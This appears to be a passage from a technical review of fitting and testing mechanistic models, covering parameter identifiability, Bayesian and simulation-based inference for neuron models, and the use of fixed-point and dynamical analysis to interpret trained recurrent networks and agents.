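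A more demanding test changes the shape of the input. One of the 2007 contests gave entrants responses to sudden steps and short pulses of current, then asked them to predict responses to other inputs, including a slow ramp. The organisers scored six features for each of two cells, including the time of the first spike and the firing rate at the beginning and end of a step. They gave the worst of the twelve scores a weight of one half, the next worst a quarter, and so on. A model that was perfect on eleven features and useless on the twelfth would get about 0.50, compared with 0.92 under an ordinary average. Few people entered, so this contest provides little evidence about which models generalise best.

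In 2008 the organisers also adapted the noise ceiling to such features by dividing the model's error by the cell's standard deviation across repetitions. If a cell fires 20 spikes on average with a standard deviation of 2, a model that fires 25 is 2.5 standard deviations away. This puts errors in spike counts, voltages and timing on a common scale.

A new stimulus can also test a specific aspect of a model's internal workings. *Jaxley* trained the retina model on images, then injected current into a single outer branch. The simulated calcium signal stayed local, which agrees with earlier experiments showing that different parts of the real cell's dendrites respond separately. For the agent that adds up hints, trials with one very large hint would be a similar test.

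### Predicting spikes without knowing the channels

The moving-threshold model predicts spikes well but describes very little of the cell's biology. Kobayashi and colleagues gave all 34 cells the same membrane time constant and resistance, so the model produces the same voltage for every cell that receives the same current. The voltage does not reset after a spike. The modeled cells differ only in three numbers that describe the threshold. The team suggests that the 10 ms component may reflect a fast sodium current and a potassium current, and the 200 ms component any of three slower currents. Because a jump size could reflect several channels, a researcher cannot use it to determine which of them the cell has.

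Leaving out individual ion channels was no disadvantage in the competitions, because the cell stayed the same between fitting and testing. A model only had to capture the combined effect of the cell's channels, and having fewer parameters made that easier. The missing channels matter when a drug blocks one of them, as in the earlier example, or when the temperature changes, as Gerstner and Naud point out. The simplest adequate model may therefore predict spikes best while providing the least information about ion channels.

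A researcher who wants to learn about a neuron's ion channels needs a model that includes them, even if its score is slightly lower, and should test the model by changing those channels. The model will reliably predict the effects of such changes only if its fitted conductances are close to the real ones, and a high score on held-out spikes does not show that they are.

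## Checking whether the data determine the parameters

A model with the wrong conductances can still predict held-out spikes well if several sets of conductances predict the same spikes. So before relying on a fitted value, a researcher has to check whether other values would fit the data equally well. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data from the experiment would determine it uniquely. It is practically identifiable if the real data, which are noisy and finite, determine it closely enough to be useful. Less noise or a longer recording can make a structurally identifiable parameter practically identifiable, but can't fix a lack of structural identifiability.

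### What perfect data leave open

In the leaky membrane equation, C dV/dt = I − gV, different parameters can produce exactly the same voltage. Suppose the experimenter knows how the current varies over time but not how large it is, perhaps because it arrives through synapses. One cell has a capacitance of 200 pF and a leak of 10 nS, and receives 0.1 nA. Another has 400 pF and 20 nS, and receives 0.2 nA. Every term in the second cell's equation is twice as large, so dV/dt is the same at every moment. Both voltages rise to 10 mV with a time constant of 20 ms.

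The voltage data determine only two ratios, g/C (0.05 per ms) and I/C (0.5 mV per ms), so an experimenter cannot distinguish these cells from voltage recordings alone. A more varied current would not help as long as its overall scale remained unknown. If the experimenter measures the size of the current, they can calculate both C and g.

The agent that adds up hints has a similar ambiguity. If we described it as multiplying each hint by an unknown gain, doubling the gain and both thresholds would leave every choice unchanged. Setting the gain to 1 removes the ambiguity without excluding any behaviour.

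Walch and Eisenberg (2015), in *Parameter identifiability and identifiable combinations in generalized Hodgkin-Huxley models*, worked out which parameters a voltage clamp can determine. Their method eliminates the variables that the experimenter cannot see. For a channel with one gate, the current is I = g m (V − E), and m approaches m∞ with time constant τ. Solving the first equation for m and substituting it into the second gives

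dI/dt = (g m∞ (V − E) − I) / τ

This equation contains only the measured current, the voltage and constants. Perfect data determine τ and the product g m∞, but not g or m∞ separately. A conductance of 20 with half the gates open gives the same current as a conductance of 40 with a quarter open, if the gate's starting value is also halved.

Walch and Eisenberg proved that, for any number of gates, the time constants are identifiable, but the maximal conductance and the steady-state gate values are identifiable only as a single product, with each gate value raised to its usual power. In a test on simulated current, they recovered time constants of 4 and 22 ms as 3.99 and 22.01 ms without a starting guess. The method relies on derivatives of the current, so they expect noise to interfere with it in real recordings.

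Hodgkin and Huxley's potassium measurements show that the rates inferred from a conductance curve can depend on the assumed maximum conductance, g. They calculated n∞ = 0.95 from a settled conductance of 20.0 and an assumed maximum of 24.3. Had they assumed a maximum of 40, they would have got n∞ = 0.84. The time constant would still be 1.1 ms, but α_n would fall from 0.87 to 0.76 per millisecond and β_n would rise from 0.04 to 0.14. The conductance curve would be identical if the starting value of n were rescaled to match.

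Extra knowledge can remove the ambiguity. Walch and Eisenberg showed that knowing the gates' initial values makes the steady-state values identifiable. Physical limits can also help. In a published model of a neuron from the brain's daily clock, they doubled the m gate and divided the h gate by eight, which left m³h unchanged, so the two versions fired identically. But the original m gate approaches 1 at high voltages, so the doubled one approaches 2, which is impossible for a fraction of open gates. Requiring every gate to stay between 0 and 1 would rule out the second version. They analysed only voltage clamp and left current clamp, the more common source of data for whole-trace fits, to later work.

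### Curvature and Fisher information

*A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) defines practical identifiability by how far small changes in the measurements move the fitted parameters. How far they move depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum. A little noise barely moves the minimum if the loss rises steeply in every direction, but can move it a long way if the loss has a long, flat valley.

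To calculate this, take the squared voltage errors, divide them by the noise variance σ² and halve their sum. At a perfect fit, the second derivatives of this loss form the Fisher information matrix,

F = SᵀWS

S contains the sensitivities ∂V/∂θ that a differentiable simulator already computes, with one row for each voltage sample and one column for each parameter. W is a diagonal matrix with 1/σ² for each sample. The inverse of F gives a lower bound on the variances and covariances of the estimates, as *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026) explains. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024) describes how to interpret the eigenvalues of F. A zero eigenvalue means that some combination of parameters can change without affecting the output, which is a structural identifiability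 problem, while a very small eigenvalue usually indicates a practical identifiability problem.

For the leaky membrane charging from rest under a constant current, with V∞ = I/g, the sensitivities to proportional changes in the three unknowns are

∂V/∂ln I = V

∂V/∂ln C = −V∞ (t/τ) exp(−t/τ)

∂V/∂ln g = −V + V∞ (t/τ) exp(−t/τ)

The voltage's sensitivities to relative changes in I, C and g add up to zero at every moment, so raising them together by one percent has no effect on the voltage, and F has a zero eigenvalue in that direction.

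If the current is known to be 0.1 nA, the zero eigenvalue disappears and perfect data would determine both C and g. Real data may still not. Suppose the experimenter samples the voltage once per millisecond with independent noise of 0.05 mV. The Fisher matrix gives these lower bounds on the standard errors:

| Recording | Samples | Error in g | Error in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 ms, once | 5 | 54% | 6% |
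| First 5 ms, repeated 20 times | 100 | 12% | 1.3% |
| First 100 ms, once | 100 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

In the first few milliseconds, almost all the current charges the membrane because the voltage is still too low to push much current through the leak. A larger leak slows the voltage rise a little, but a slightly smaller capacitance offsets this, so a short recording can hardly distinguish the two changes. Repeating the short recording averages out noise, but one long recording with the same total number of samples determines the leak more than a hundred times as precisely.

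This calculation requires only a simulation and its sensitivities, so a researcher can do it before the experiment. But it examines only the neighbourhood of one set of parameters, so it cannot reveal an equally good set elsewhere.

### Similar rhythms from different circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) looked for such distant solutions by simulating 20,250,000 versions of a small circuit. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron in a lobster's stomatogastric ganglion fire bursts in a fixed order. Their model had three neurons, a pacemaker and two followers called LP and PY, connected by seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different ion-channel conductances. Each synapse had one of five or six strengths between 0 and 100 nS. This gave 150 combinations of neurons and 135,000 combinations of synapses.

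In about 20 percent of the simulated circuits (4,047,375), the neurons burst in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each neuron's bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters. They kept only the circuits in which every feature lay within two standard deviations of the animals' mean. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total, which still included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength tested. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nS in only 0.1 percent of these circuits and is also weak in real lobsters.

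The animals differ, so a range of two standard deviations is fairly generous. Prinz and colleagues also selected circuits that were within 10 percent of a chosen example in all 15 features. They found 534 matches for an example with a fast rhythm, 633 for a medium one and 207 for a slow one, and most synapse strengths still varied over their whole range.

Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when different parameters or mechanisms produce nearly the same activity. This differs from structural non-identifiability because the voltage traces of these circuits were similar but not identical, so a more exact comparison could separate many of them. However, a modeller who wants to explain the rhythm in general, across animals and despite noise, cannot require an exact match.

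The 2.2 percent depends on which synapse strengths and neurons the team chose to test, so it is not the probability that a random circuit works. The simulations also don't show that real lobsters vary as much as the models. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues critically re-examined that conclusion in *Models wagging the dog*, in light of their own experiments and models. Prinz and colleagues pointed out that real circuits must also work when chemical signals change their neurons and synapses, which might rule out many of the combinations that work under normal conditions.

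### Why one best fit misleads

Suppose a cell's 10 nS leak comes from two kinds of channel with the same reversal potential, and the injected current is 0.1 nA. The voltage depends only on the sum of the two conductances, so gradient descent might return 7 and 3 nS from one starting point and 4 and 6 nS from another. Both pairs fit perfectly, but if a drug blocks the second channel, the first pair predicts that the cell will settle at 14 mV above rest and the second predicts 25 mV. A researcher who sees only one fit gets a precise prediction with no sign that it depends on the starting point.

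A posterior distribution shows the alternatives. Bayes' rule gives the probability of parameters θ after seeing data x:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ)

The prior p(θ) expresses what the researcher knew beforehand, often just a plausible range, and the likelihood p(x | θ) measures how well the parameters explain the data. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the two leaks would be a narrow ridge along the line where they add up to 10 nS. The ridge would span the permitted range, and its width would reflect the noise. A prediction calculated from many points on the ridge would correctly have a wide error bar.

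For most mechanistic models the likelihood is hard to calculate, especially if the simulation is random or the researcher wants to match summaries such as firing rate. Simulation-based inference avoids calculating it. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020), Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues draw many parameter sets from the prior, simulate each one and record its features. They then train a neural network to estimate, from the features, a probability distribution over the parameters that could have produced them. Given the features of a real recording, the trained network returns an approximate posterior. The simulator does not have to be differentiable. If one recording matters most, researchers can use the first estimate to focus further simulations on the more probable parameters.

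The network can represent several separate solutions. In one test, Gonçalves and colleagues described the pattern of light that a visual neuron responds to with a formula in which some rotated patterns are equivalent, so the posterior should have several peaks. It did, and it agreed with a slower reference method. Reporting a mean with an error bar would be misleading here, because the average of several peaks may not fit the data. In Hodgkin-Huxley models, the posterior narrowed as the researchers added features of the voltage trace.

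A trained network can also handle new recordings without further simulation. Gonçalves and colleagues applied one network to 350 published potassium-channel models, estimating eight parameters of each from 55 features. However, according to *Methods and considerations for estimating parameters in biophysically detailed neural models*, a network that must work for many recordings can infer fewer parameters at once than a method that concentrates its simulations on one recording.

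A differentiable simulator makes it possible to explore the posterior directly using gradients. After fitting 1,390 conductances, the *Jaxley* team used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a parameter set as the position of a particle on the loss surface. Each iteration gives the particle a random push, uses the gradient to follow its path for a few steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, the particle visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The team ran 200 chains of 500 iterations each and kept the last position from each chain.

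All the resulting parameter sets were meant to match the same synthetic recording of every branch. The density of one sodium channel about 400 micrometres from the cell body was very similar across the sets, but some conductances elsewhere varied widely. Even a voltage recording from the whole cell left part of the model undetermined. The prior also favoured similar conductances in neighbouring branches, so some of the agreement between sets may come from the prior rather than the data. The 200 samples can show how much each conductance varies, but they are too few to show how all 1,390 vary together.

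### Families of models from spike times

Spike times contain less information than a voltage trace, so they leave more parameters undetermined. In *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times*, Brandoit, Ernst and colleagues (2026) therefore produce a family of models for each recording rather than a single one. Their method summarises the conductances in three numbers, which measure how strongly the channels amplify or oppose a voltage change on fast, slow and very slow timescales. They calculate these numbers at the cell's threshold voltage, where the numbers account for most of the spontaneous activity in the models they used. For example, a negative slow value goes with bursting and a positive one with single spikes.

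A neural network trained on 1.2 million simulated neurons first estimates a distribution over these values from the spike times. A second algorithm then chooses some conductances at random and solves for the rest so that together they produce the required values. The stomatogastric neuron model used as a test has eight conductances and at most three equations to constrain them, so each random choice gives another member of the family. Calcium makes this model's equations nonlinear, so the algorithm repeats the calculation five times, which reduces the remaining error about fifteenfold. The whole process takes milliseconds.

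The three numbers also explain why members of the family behave alike, which is not obvious from a posterior over eight conductances. But the method assumes the researcher already knows the channel types, gate equations, capacitance and reversal potentials. How often a conductance value appears in the family also depends partly on how the algorithm draws its random values, so the spread of the family does not necessarily show how probable each value is.

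### When the equations are uncertain too

A posterior over parameters assumes that one of the parameter sets is right, but for real cells, none of them may be. Bernaerts, Deistler and colleagues (2025), in *Combined statistical-biophysical modeling links ion channel genes to physiology*, fitted 13 parameters of a Hodgkin-Huxley-type model to 955 neurons from the mouse motor cortex. They trained an inference network on 7 million simulations, each summarised by 23 features. Standard inference did badly on the real cells. About 18 percent of the parameter sets drawn from its posteriors gave simulations in which at least one feature was undefined, often because the model did not spike.

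The cause was a small, systematic difference between the model and the cells. Real recordings fell in a region of feature space that the simulations hardly reached, so the network had to extrapolate. Bernaerts and colleagues added a little noise to the simulated features during training, which did not correct the model's equations but made the network tolerate small mismatches. The failures fell to 6 percent, and the average distance between simulated and recorded features fell from 6.6 to 5.1 in standardised units. But the closest original simulations were on average only 2.6 from the recordings, so even the improved posteriors contained many mediocre fits.

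If the doubt concerns which channels a cell has, a researcher can include that choice in the inference. Schröder and Macke (2024), in *Simultaneous Identification of Models and Parameters of Scientific Simulators*, write the joint posterior over a model M and its parameters as

p(M, θ | x) = p(M | x) p(θ | M, x)

The method trains one network for each factor, using simulations of many different models. The Hodgkin-Huxley model always had leak, sodium and potassium channels, and could also have a slow (M-type) potassium channel, a calcium channel, or both. On 1,000 synthetic traces, the method scored 0.85 on average at identifying these two optional channels. The score rose to 0.96 for the 439 traces that contained spikes. The optional channels have little effect on the voltage in a silent trace. For four of ten real recordings from the Allen database, the method favoured including the calcium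 channel, which earlier fits had left out.

Schröder and Macke also tried models of decision-making, in which evidence drifts noisily until it reaches a boundary. In one synthetic example, the true model had a leak, so older evidence gradually faded. The method assigned a probability of 0.75 to this model and 0.25 to a version without the leak. The second version compensated with a shorter delay before the decision process began and a boundary that started higher and fell faster. The agent's running total fades if λ is below 1, so an estimate of its thresholds could likewise depend on whether the researcher allowed for fading.

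Both channels in the neuron example came from a list that Schröder and Macke wrote. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, let a language model write and revise entire simulators. They weight each simulator by its marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior for its parameters. Flexibility that fits the data only at a few finely tuned settings does not raise a model's weight, because the average includes all the settings that fit badly. Starting from a basic Hodgkin-Huxley model and ten Allen recordings, the method repeatedly favoured adding a slow M-type potassium current. Several versions paired this current with different second channels and explained the data about equally well.

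The recordings supported a slow current but did not determine which other channels the cells had. The posterior also covers only the models that the language model proposes, so an equation it does not propose gets no probability, however well it would fit. The likelihoods are also estimates from a neural network.

### Better experiments

When the data don't determine a parameter, a different measurement often helps more than further optimisation. For the two leaks, the experimenter can block the second channel with a drug and inject the same current again. If the voltage is then 14 mV, the remaining leak is 7 nS and the blocked channel supplied the other 3 nS. This works only if the drug doesn't affect the other channels.

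Richer stimuli can help when a parameter has little effect on the recorded activity. *Physics-constrained inference of somatic dynamics from dendritic recordings with sparse somatic supervision* (Oujbara, Ambrosio and Aziz-Alaoui, 2026) estimated conductances in a simulated neuron with one compartment for the cell body and one for the dendrite. The cell body's maximal sodium conductance is 480 times its M-type potassium conductance and drives every spike, so a brief recording of spikes may constrain the M-type conductance only loosely. A long current step followed by a pause would give the slow M-type current time to build up and decay.

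Their results improved when they added a second recording site. Given only the dendrite's voltage, their method reconstructed a smooth voltage in the cell body with no spikes, and was wrong by 10 to 14 mV. When they added the cell body's voltage at 1 percent of the time points, the method recovered every spike. With 5 percent, the voltage error fell to about 2 mV, and the estimates of the cell body's sodium conductance and main potassium conductance were within 0.1 percent of the true values.

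Jones and Kording varied the stimulation sites as well as the recording sites. They generated noiseless data from a six-compartment neuron with known sodium and potassium conductances in each compartment, then tried to recover all 12 by gradient descent. The table shows how much the loss and the average errors in the conductances fell during fitting.

| Compartments stimulated | Compartments recorded | Loss | Sodium error | Potassium error |
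|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | −99.98% | −98% | −97% |
| All | Cell body only | −99.8% | −71% | −51% |
| Cell body only | All | −47% | −7% | +22% |

The fit came close to the true values when every compartment was both stimulated and recorded. When every compartment was recorded but current entered only at the cell body, the potassium estimates ended further from the true values than they started.

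The two incomplete experiments seem to have failed for different reasons. With only the cell body recorded, the loss was almost zero while the conductances were still far from their true values, so the voltage there depended only weakly on some of them. The errors were still falling when training stopped, and Jones and Kording think longer training might have recovered the true values. With only the cell body stimulated, the loss stayed high. The true parameters would have given zero loss, so the optimiser had not found the best fit, and its errors are weak evidence of what the data could determine. The larger model with 184 compartments had the same problem. With ten sites stimulated and every compartment recorded, the potassium error fell by about two thirds in each of three runs, but the sodium error hardly changed in two and grew by 19 percent in the third.

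### Recovery tests on synthetic data

Jones and Kording's experiment is a synthetic recovery test, which any researcher can run before trusting a fit. The researcher chooses the parameters, simulates the planned experiment, and fits the model to the simulated data as if they were a real recording. The simulation should have the same stimulus, recording sites, length and noise as the real experiment. Jones and Kording used no noise, so their result is a best case. It also helps to choose true parameters near those fitted to the real cell, because a parameter that is easy to recover when a neuron spikes may be impossible to recover when it is silent.

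One success could be luck, especially if the optimiser started near the answer. Repeating the test with many true values and starting points shows how often the method recovers the true values. If the method returns a posterior, the test can also check the stated uncertainty. A 90 percent interval should contain the true value in about 90 percent of the simulations. Schröder and Macke used a related check, which ranks each true value among samples from its posterior. Their Hodgkin-Huxley posteriors were fairly well calibrated overall, but they were slightly too wide for the leak conductance and systematically off for the leak's reversal potential.

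These tests usually generate the data with the same equations that they fit, so they cannot detect the kind of mismatch that Bernaerts and colleagues found in real neurons. A harder test is to simulate the data with a slightly different model, such as one with an extra slow potassium channel, and fit the original model to it. If the sodium estimate is far from its true value but the voltage still fits well, a similar omission when fitting a real cell could cause the same error without any visible sign in the fit.

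## What changes when the recorded system is a trained network

Fitting a model to a trained network avoids some of the hardest problems of fitting one to a neuron, but it introduces others. The table compares the two kinds of system.

| | Living neuron | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| What can researchers record? | Voltage at one or a few sites, or total current at a held voltage, with noise | Every activation and every weight, without noise |
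| What can they set? | The injected current or the voltage, and some channels through drugs | Any input, activation or weight |
| Do runs repeat exactly? | No, spikes shift and sometimes disappear | Yes, given the same inputs, starting state and random numbers |
| Do researchers know the equations in advance? | They know the general form, but may be missing a channel | They know the full update rule, but no shorter set of equations |
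| How many state variables are there? | 4 in the Hodgkin-Huxley model, 12 in the zebra finch model | 64 in the example agent, often millions in a transformer |

Interventions can be much more precise in a network than in a cell. For instance, a researcher could set unit 17 to zero at step 5 and leave everything else alone.

A trained network's runs repeat exactly, so its noise ceiling is perfect prediction, and a poor score cannot be attributed to noise. If the agent draws its actions at random, the researcher can save the random numbers and reuse them. Parallel processors sometimes add numbers in a different order from run to run, which causes tiny rounding differences unless the software fixes the order.

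The researcher can read the example agent's 4,419 weights directly but still lacks a short description of the agent. Estimating the weights from its activity would therefore achieve nothing.

The description has to be short because people have to reason with it. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that the Hodgkin-Huxley model both predicts and explains the spike because its four variables are few enough for a person to simulate mentally. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, generally assume that networks have comparable descriptions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls this assumption a belief that guides the field. It could be false for a particular network.

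Guessing the description of a trained network from its task is risky. The Transmitter reports on an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but this did not show that it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. When the team trained it further to output the forces, the implied law differed from one subset of the data to another. This evidence is indirect, since the extra training might have failed to bring out a law that the network did use.

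### Two separate literatures

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers have often noticed that they face similar problems. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that leading interpretability researchers have called their field the neuroscience of artificial networks, and that early work on image models used methods familiar from the study of vision. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) observes that several successful brain models leave out ion channels and resemble trained artificial networks in structure. But according to *Towards a unified interpretability*, many approaches in each field remain unknown in the other.

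*Model reduction as interpretability*, a post by a neuroscientist on the forum LessWrong, is the closest proposal to using neuron models as a template. The author and a colleague started from detailed simulations of neurons in the rat cortex responding to a touch on a whisker. They grouped the incoming signals by type, distance from the cell body and how recently they arrived, then searched for the weights that best predicted a spike. A weighted sum of the inputs, with a penalty if the cell had just fired, predicted the output with 97 percent accuracy. The same form worked for seven neuron models with different shapes and channels.

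The 97 percent is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a cell spikes in 3 percent of time bins, a model that always predicts silence would also score 97 percent. The reduced model also describes only one condition, passive touch under anaesthesia. Another version of *Model reduction as interpretability* says the method has not yet been tried on language models.

That proposal is about simplifying a detailed model. It does not cover the wider procedure of fitting stated equations by gradient descent, testing them on held-out recordings and checking whether the data determine the parameters. No one appears to have proposed that procedure as a template for trained agents, so the comparison draws on two separate bodies of research.

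### The condition a description must satisfy

Write h for the network's hidden state, which the earlier example called z, and u for its input. The network's update rule is h_next = F(h, u). For the mechanistic description, write z for its variables, which should be few, G for its update rule and p for the map that calculates z from h. The description is right about the dynamics if

p(F(h, u)) = G(p(h), u)

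for every hidden state that the agent reaches and every input it might receive there. The left side runs the network for one step and then translates the result into the description's variables. The right side translates first and then runs the description. The two routes must give the same answer.

The variables must also determine the action. If the agent chooses a = A(h), there must be an output rule r such that A(h) = r(p(h)). For an agent that samples its actions, r gives the probability of each action.

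A network with two units and no tanh shows why a description needs both conditions. Suppose its update rule is

h₁ → 0.5 h₁ + 0.4 h₂ + 0.8 u

h₂ → 0.4 h₁ + 0.5 h₂ + 0.2 u

Adding the two lines shows that h₁ + h₂ becomes 0.9 (h₁ + h₂) + u, so the sum is a running total with λ = 0.9 and satisfies the first condition exactly. The difference h₁ − h₂ becomes 0.1 (h₁ − h₂) + 0.6 u, so it also satisfies the condition exactly. If the network chooses right when the sum passes a threshold, the running total is the correct description, and the difference has no effect on behaviour.

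Suppose instead that the network chooses right when h₁ alone passes a threshold. After a single hint of size 1, starting from zero, h₁ is 0.8 and half the running total is 0.5. One step later, with no new hint, the values are 0.48 and 0.45. A researcher who tested the running total only after steps without a hint would find it almost right and miss that it fails just after a hint. An exact description would be no shorter than the network itself, because it would need both the sum and the difference.

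In the 64-unit agent, every activation passes through tanh, which is nonlinear, so a weighted sum will generally satisfy the condition only approximately. A researcher has to measure the difference between the condition's two sides on states the agent visits and decide how much error to accept. Small errors can build up, so with λ = 0.9, a constant error of 0.01 per step eventually puts the running total off by 0.1.

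The equation alone has useless solutions. A map that sends every hidden state to zero satisfies it, but the action cannot be determined from the result. Setting z equal to h satisfies both conditions but does not shorten the description. If p is continuous and has a continuous inverse, the two systems are topologically conjugate, but a short description normally discards information, so p has no inverse.

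A trained network may also have several good descriptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that more than one algorithm could match the same network's internal states, and that one algorithm could match different parts of the same network. Degeneracy is therefore a problem for trained networks too, even when every activation and weight can be observed.

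### Finding fixed points

To propose a description, researchers often start by looking for places where the network's activity would stay put. At a fixed point, F(h, u) = h for some constant input u. The standard way to find one comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, and minimises

q(h) = ½ |F(h, u) − h|²

The quantity q is half the squared distance that the hidden state moves in one step. In continuous time, as in their networks, the speed dh/dt replaces the difference. The method minimises q with an optimisation like those used to fit neuron models, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the hidden state. It starts from many states that the network visits during its task. A state where q reaches zero is a fixed point, and one where q is tiny but not zero is a slow point, which can act as a memory for the length of a task.

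Near a fixed point, the dynamics are approximately linear, so the researcher can calculate which disturbances shrink and which grow. In the two-unit network without input, the only fixed point is zero. A disturbance to the sum shrinks by 10 percent per step, and a disturbance to the difference shrinks by 90 percent. After ten steps, 35 percent of the first remains and almost none of the second. The researcher can therefore find the running total without guessing it beforehand, because it is the only quantity that lasts.

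Sussillo and Barak applied this to a network of 1,000 units that had to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three inputs. Starting from 600 states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of signs. Another 16 were saddles that attract activity from every direction except one, along which they push it away. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

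The saddles controlled the switches between memories. As the researchers increased the size of a pulse, the activity passed closer to a saddle and then crossed to the new memory. This is better evidence than the map of fixed points alone, because it connects the saddle to a change in the memory the network holds.

A second network, with 200 units, generated sine waves at 51 frequencies. Its activity circled far from any fixed point, but the linear dynamics at the fixed point inside each loop predicted the frequency well. A third network, with 100 units, had to average the last two pulses it received, and it held the two values on a nearly flat surface of slow points. Sussillo and Barak replaced this network with a patchwork of linear systems, one for each of 2,000 slow points. On new pulses, the patchwork's mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the newest value and 0.074 for moving the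 previous value into the older slot. They noted that their tasks were deliberately simple and that the method might not work on harder ones.

A slow point also depends on a cut-off for q that the researcher chooses. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid this by fitting a curved surface that passes through a fixed point and attracts nearby activity. They applied the method to a 100-unit network that decides whether a signal is positive or negative while ignoring a second signal. With the signals on and held constant, one variable η was enough:

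dη/dt = a₁η + a₂η² + a₃η³ + a₄η⁴ + a₅η⁵

The equation has two stable fixed points, one for each choice, and an unstable one between them. Its normalised trajectory error was about 0.03 after brief initial effects had died away. This mechanistic description is close to complete because it includes the variable, the map, the update rule and the choice.

It also changed the explanation of the network. Earlier work had described a line of slow points and explained the choice as the signal pushing activity off the line in one direction or the other. Marraffa and colleagues found that the signal instead moves the unstable fixed point, changing which starting states lead to each choice. One weak signal pushed activity directly towards the wrong choice, but the network could still choose correctly. A map of slow points had not been enough to tell the two mechanisms apart.

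### Networks that imitate a hidden Markov model

Fixed points are less informative when noise drives the behaviour. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks to imitate a process that switches at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for three possible outputs. The simplest version had two states, with a 5 percent chance of switching at each step and a 99 percent chance of giving the current state's main output. Other versions had up to five states in a chain, three fully connected states, or four states in a ring.

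The networks had 50, 150 or 200 units and received only random noise as input. The loss compared batches of generated sequences with batches of target sequences, since there was no single correct sequence. The trained networks closely matched the targets' output frequencies and transitions. The team then analysed networks with 150 units and 100 noise inputs.

Without noise, the network's activity settled at a single fixed point whatever its starting state. This contradicts the obvious hypothesis that such a network has one stable fixed point for each hidden state and that noise moves it between them. When noise was present, the activity travelled around a closed orbit, slowing in regions that favoured different outputs and moving quickly between them. Networks that imitated longer chains represented the intermediate states by how the output weights lined up with the orbit, without developing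 more slow regions.

Torre and colleagues divided the activity by how long the network took, on average, to change its most likely output. This took more than 8 steps in the slow regions, 2 to 8 steps in the "kick-zones" at their edges, and fewer than 2 steps in the fast transitions. They then started many runs from the same state, with either identical or fresh noise. Fresh noise made the runs spread out in a slow region but hardly affected them once a transition had begun.

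In the two-state network, two groups of three units triggered the switches, one group for each direction. Each unit outputs zero when its total input is negative, so these six were off in the slow regions and turned on as a transition began. Two larger populations, about 70 units in all, accumulated the noise that turned the trigger units on. Silencing the trigger units, or cutting off the noise that reached them, kept the network's activity in its current region. Doubling the trigger units' activity made the network's activity overshoot the next region. Manipulating units outside the noise-accumulating populations did not stop the switching.

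The interventions are strong evidence for the trigger units. A search for fixed points with the input turned off would have found one resting point and missed everything that produced the behaviour.

### Agents that repeat a route

An agent's actions also change what it observes next. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents that played Procgen video games or navigated mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, seeing only the 3-by-3 area around them. The team trained plain recurrent networks, gated ones called GRUs, and the more recent Mamba, using either PPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, or an evolutionary search. Each agent attempted the same maze or level several times in a row. Its position returned to the start after each attempt, but its hidden state carried over, so it could remember what it had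 learned.

Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state followed a closed loop. After one lap it returned to within about 0.00001 of its starting point, measured across all its units. Small disturbances died away, whereas in untrained networks they grew. But in two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, the hidden state often took much longer to return after a disturbance, probably because moving enemies and fish kept changing what the agent saw.

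The loops alone are weak evidence about the mechanism. Li and colleagues prove that any network in which disturbances shrink will settle into a loop if its input repeats, and an agent that follows the same route sees the same things on every lap. They therefore replayed one lap's observations to the network, starting from 100,000 random hidden states. Many runs settled into loops that produced the wrong actions, which in a real maze would have changed the observations and broken the loop. They kept only the loops whose actions matched the original route.

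They then compared the loops with the routes using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pair of directions, one in each dataset, along which the data correlate most strongly, then searches for further pairs. Across mazes and games, the first ten correlations were all above 0.7. In an untrained network that they forced to produce the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after the third.

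The strongest evidence comes from transplanting hidden states. An agent new to a maze usually took about 250 steps to settle on the best route. It took about 50 steps when the team gave it the most strongly correlated directions from a settled agent's hidden state and randomised the rest. The advantage disappeared when they randomised only those directions and kept everything else. A few directions therefore held most of what the agent needed to remember about the maze. They are a good candidate for the map p, but a full mechanistic description would also need their update rule.

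Li and colleagues treat the agent and its environment as one system, whose joint state combines the hidden state with, for instance, the agent's position in the maze. Explaining the loops requires this joint system because neither the agent nor the environment produces them alone. The condition on p is easier to check because it has to hold for each input separately, wherever that input comes from, so a researcher can test it on recorded observations without modelling the maze.

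### Effective dimension

If a few directions matter, a natural first step is to count how many the activity uses. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in the hidden state and ranks them by variance, meaning how much the activity varies along each. The participation ratio turns those variances v₁, v₂, … into one number:

PR = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

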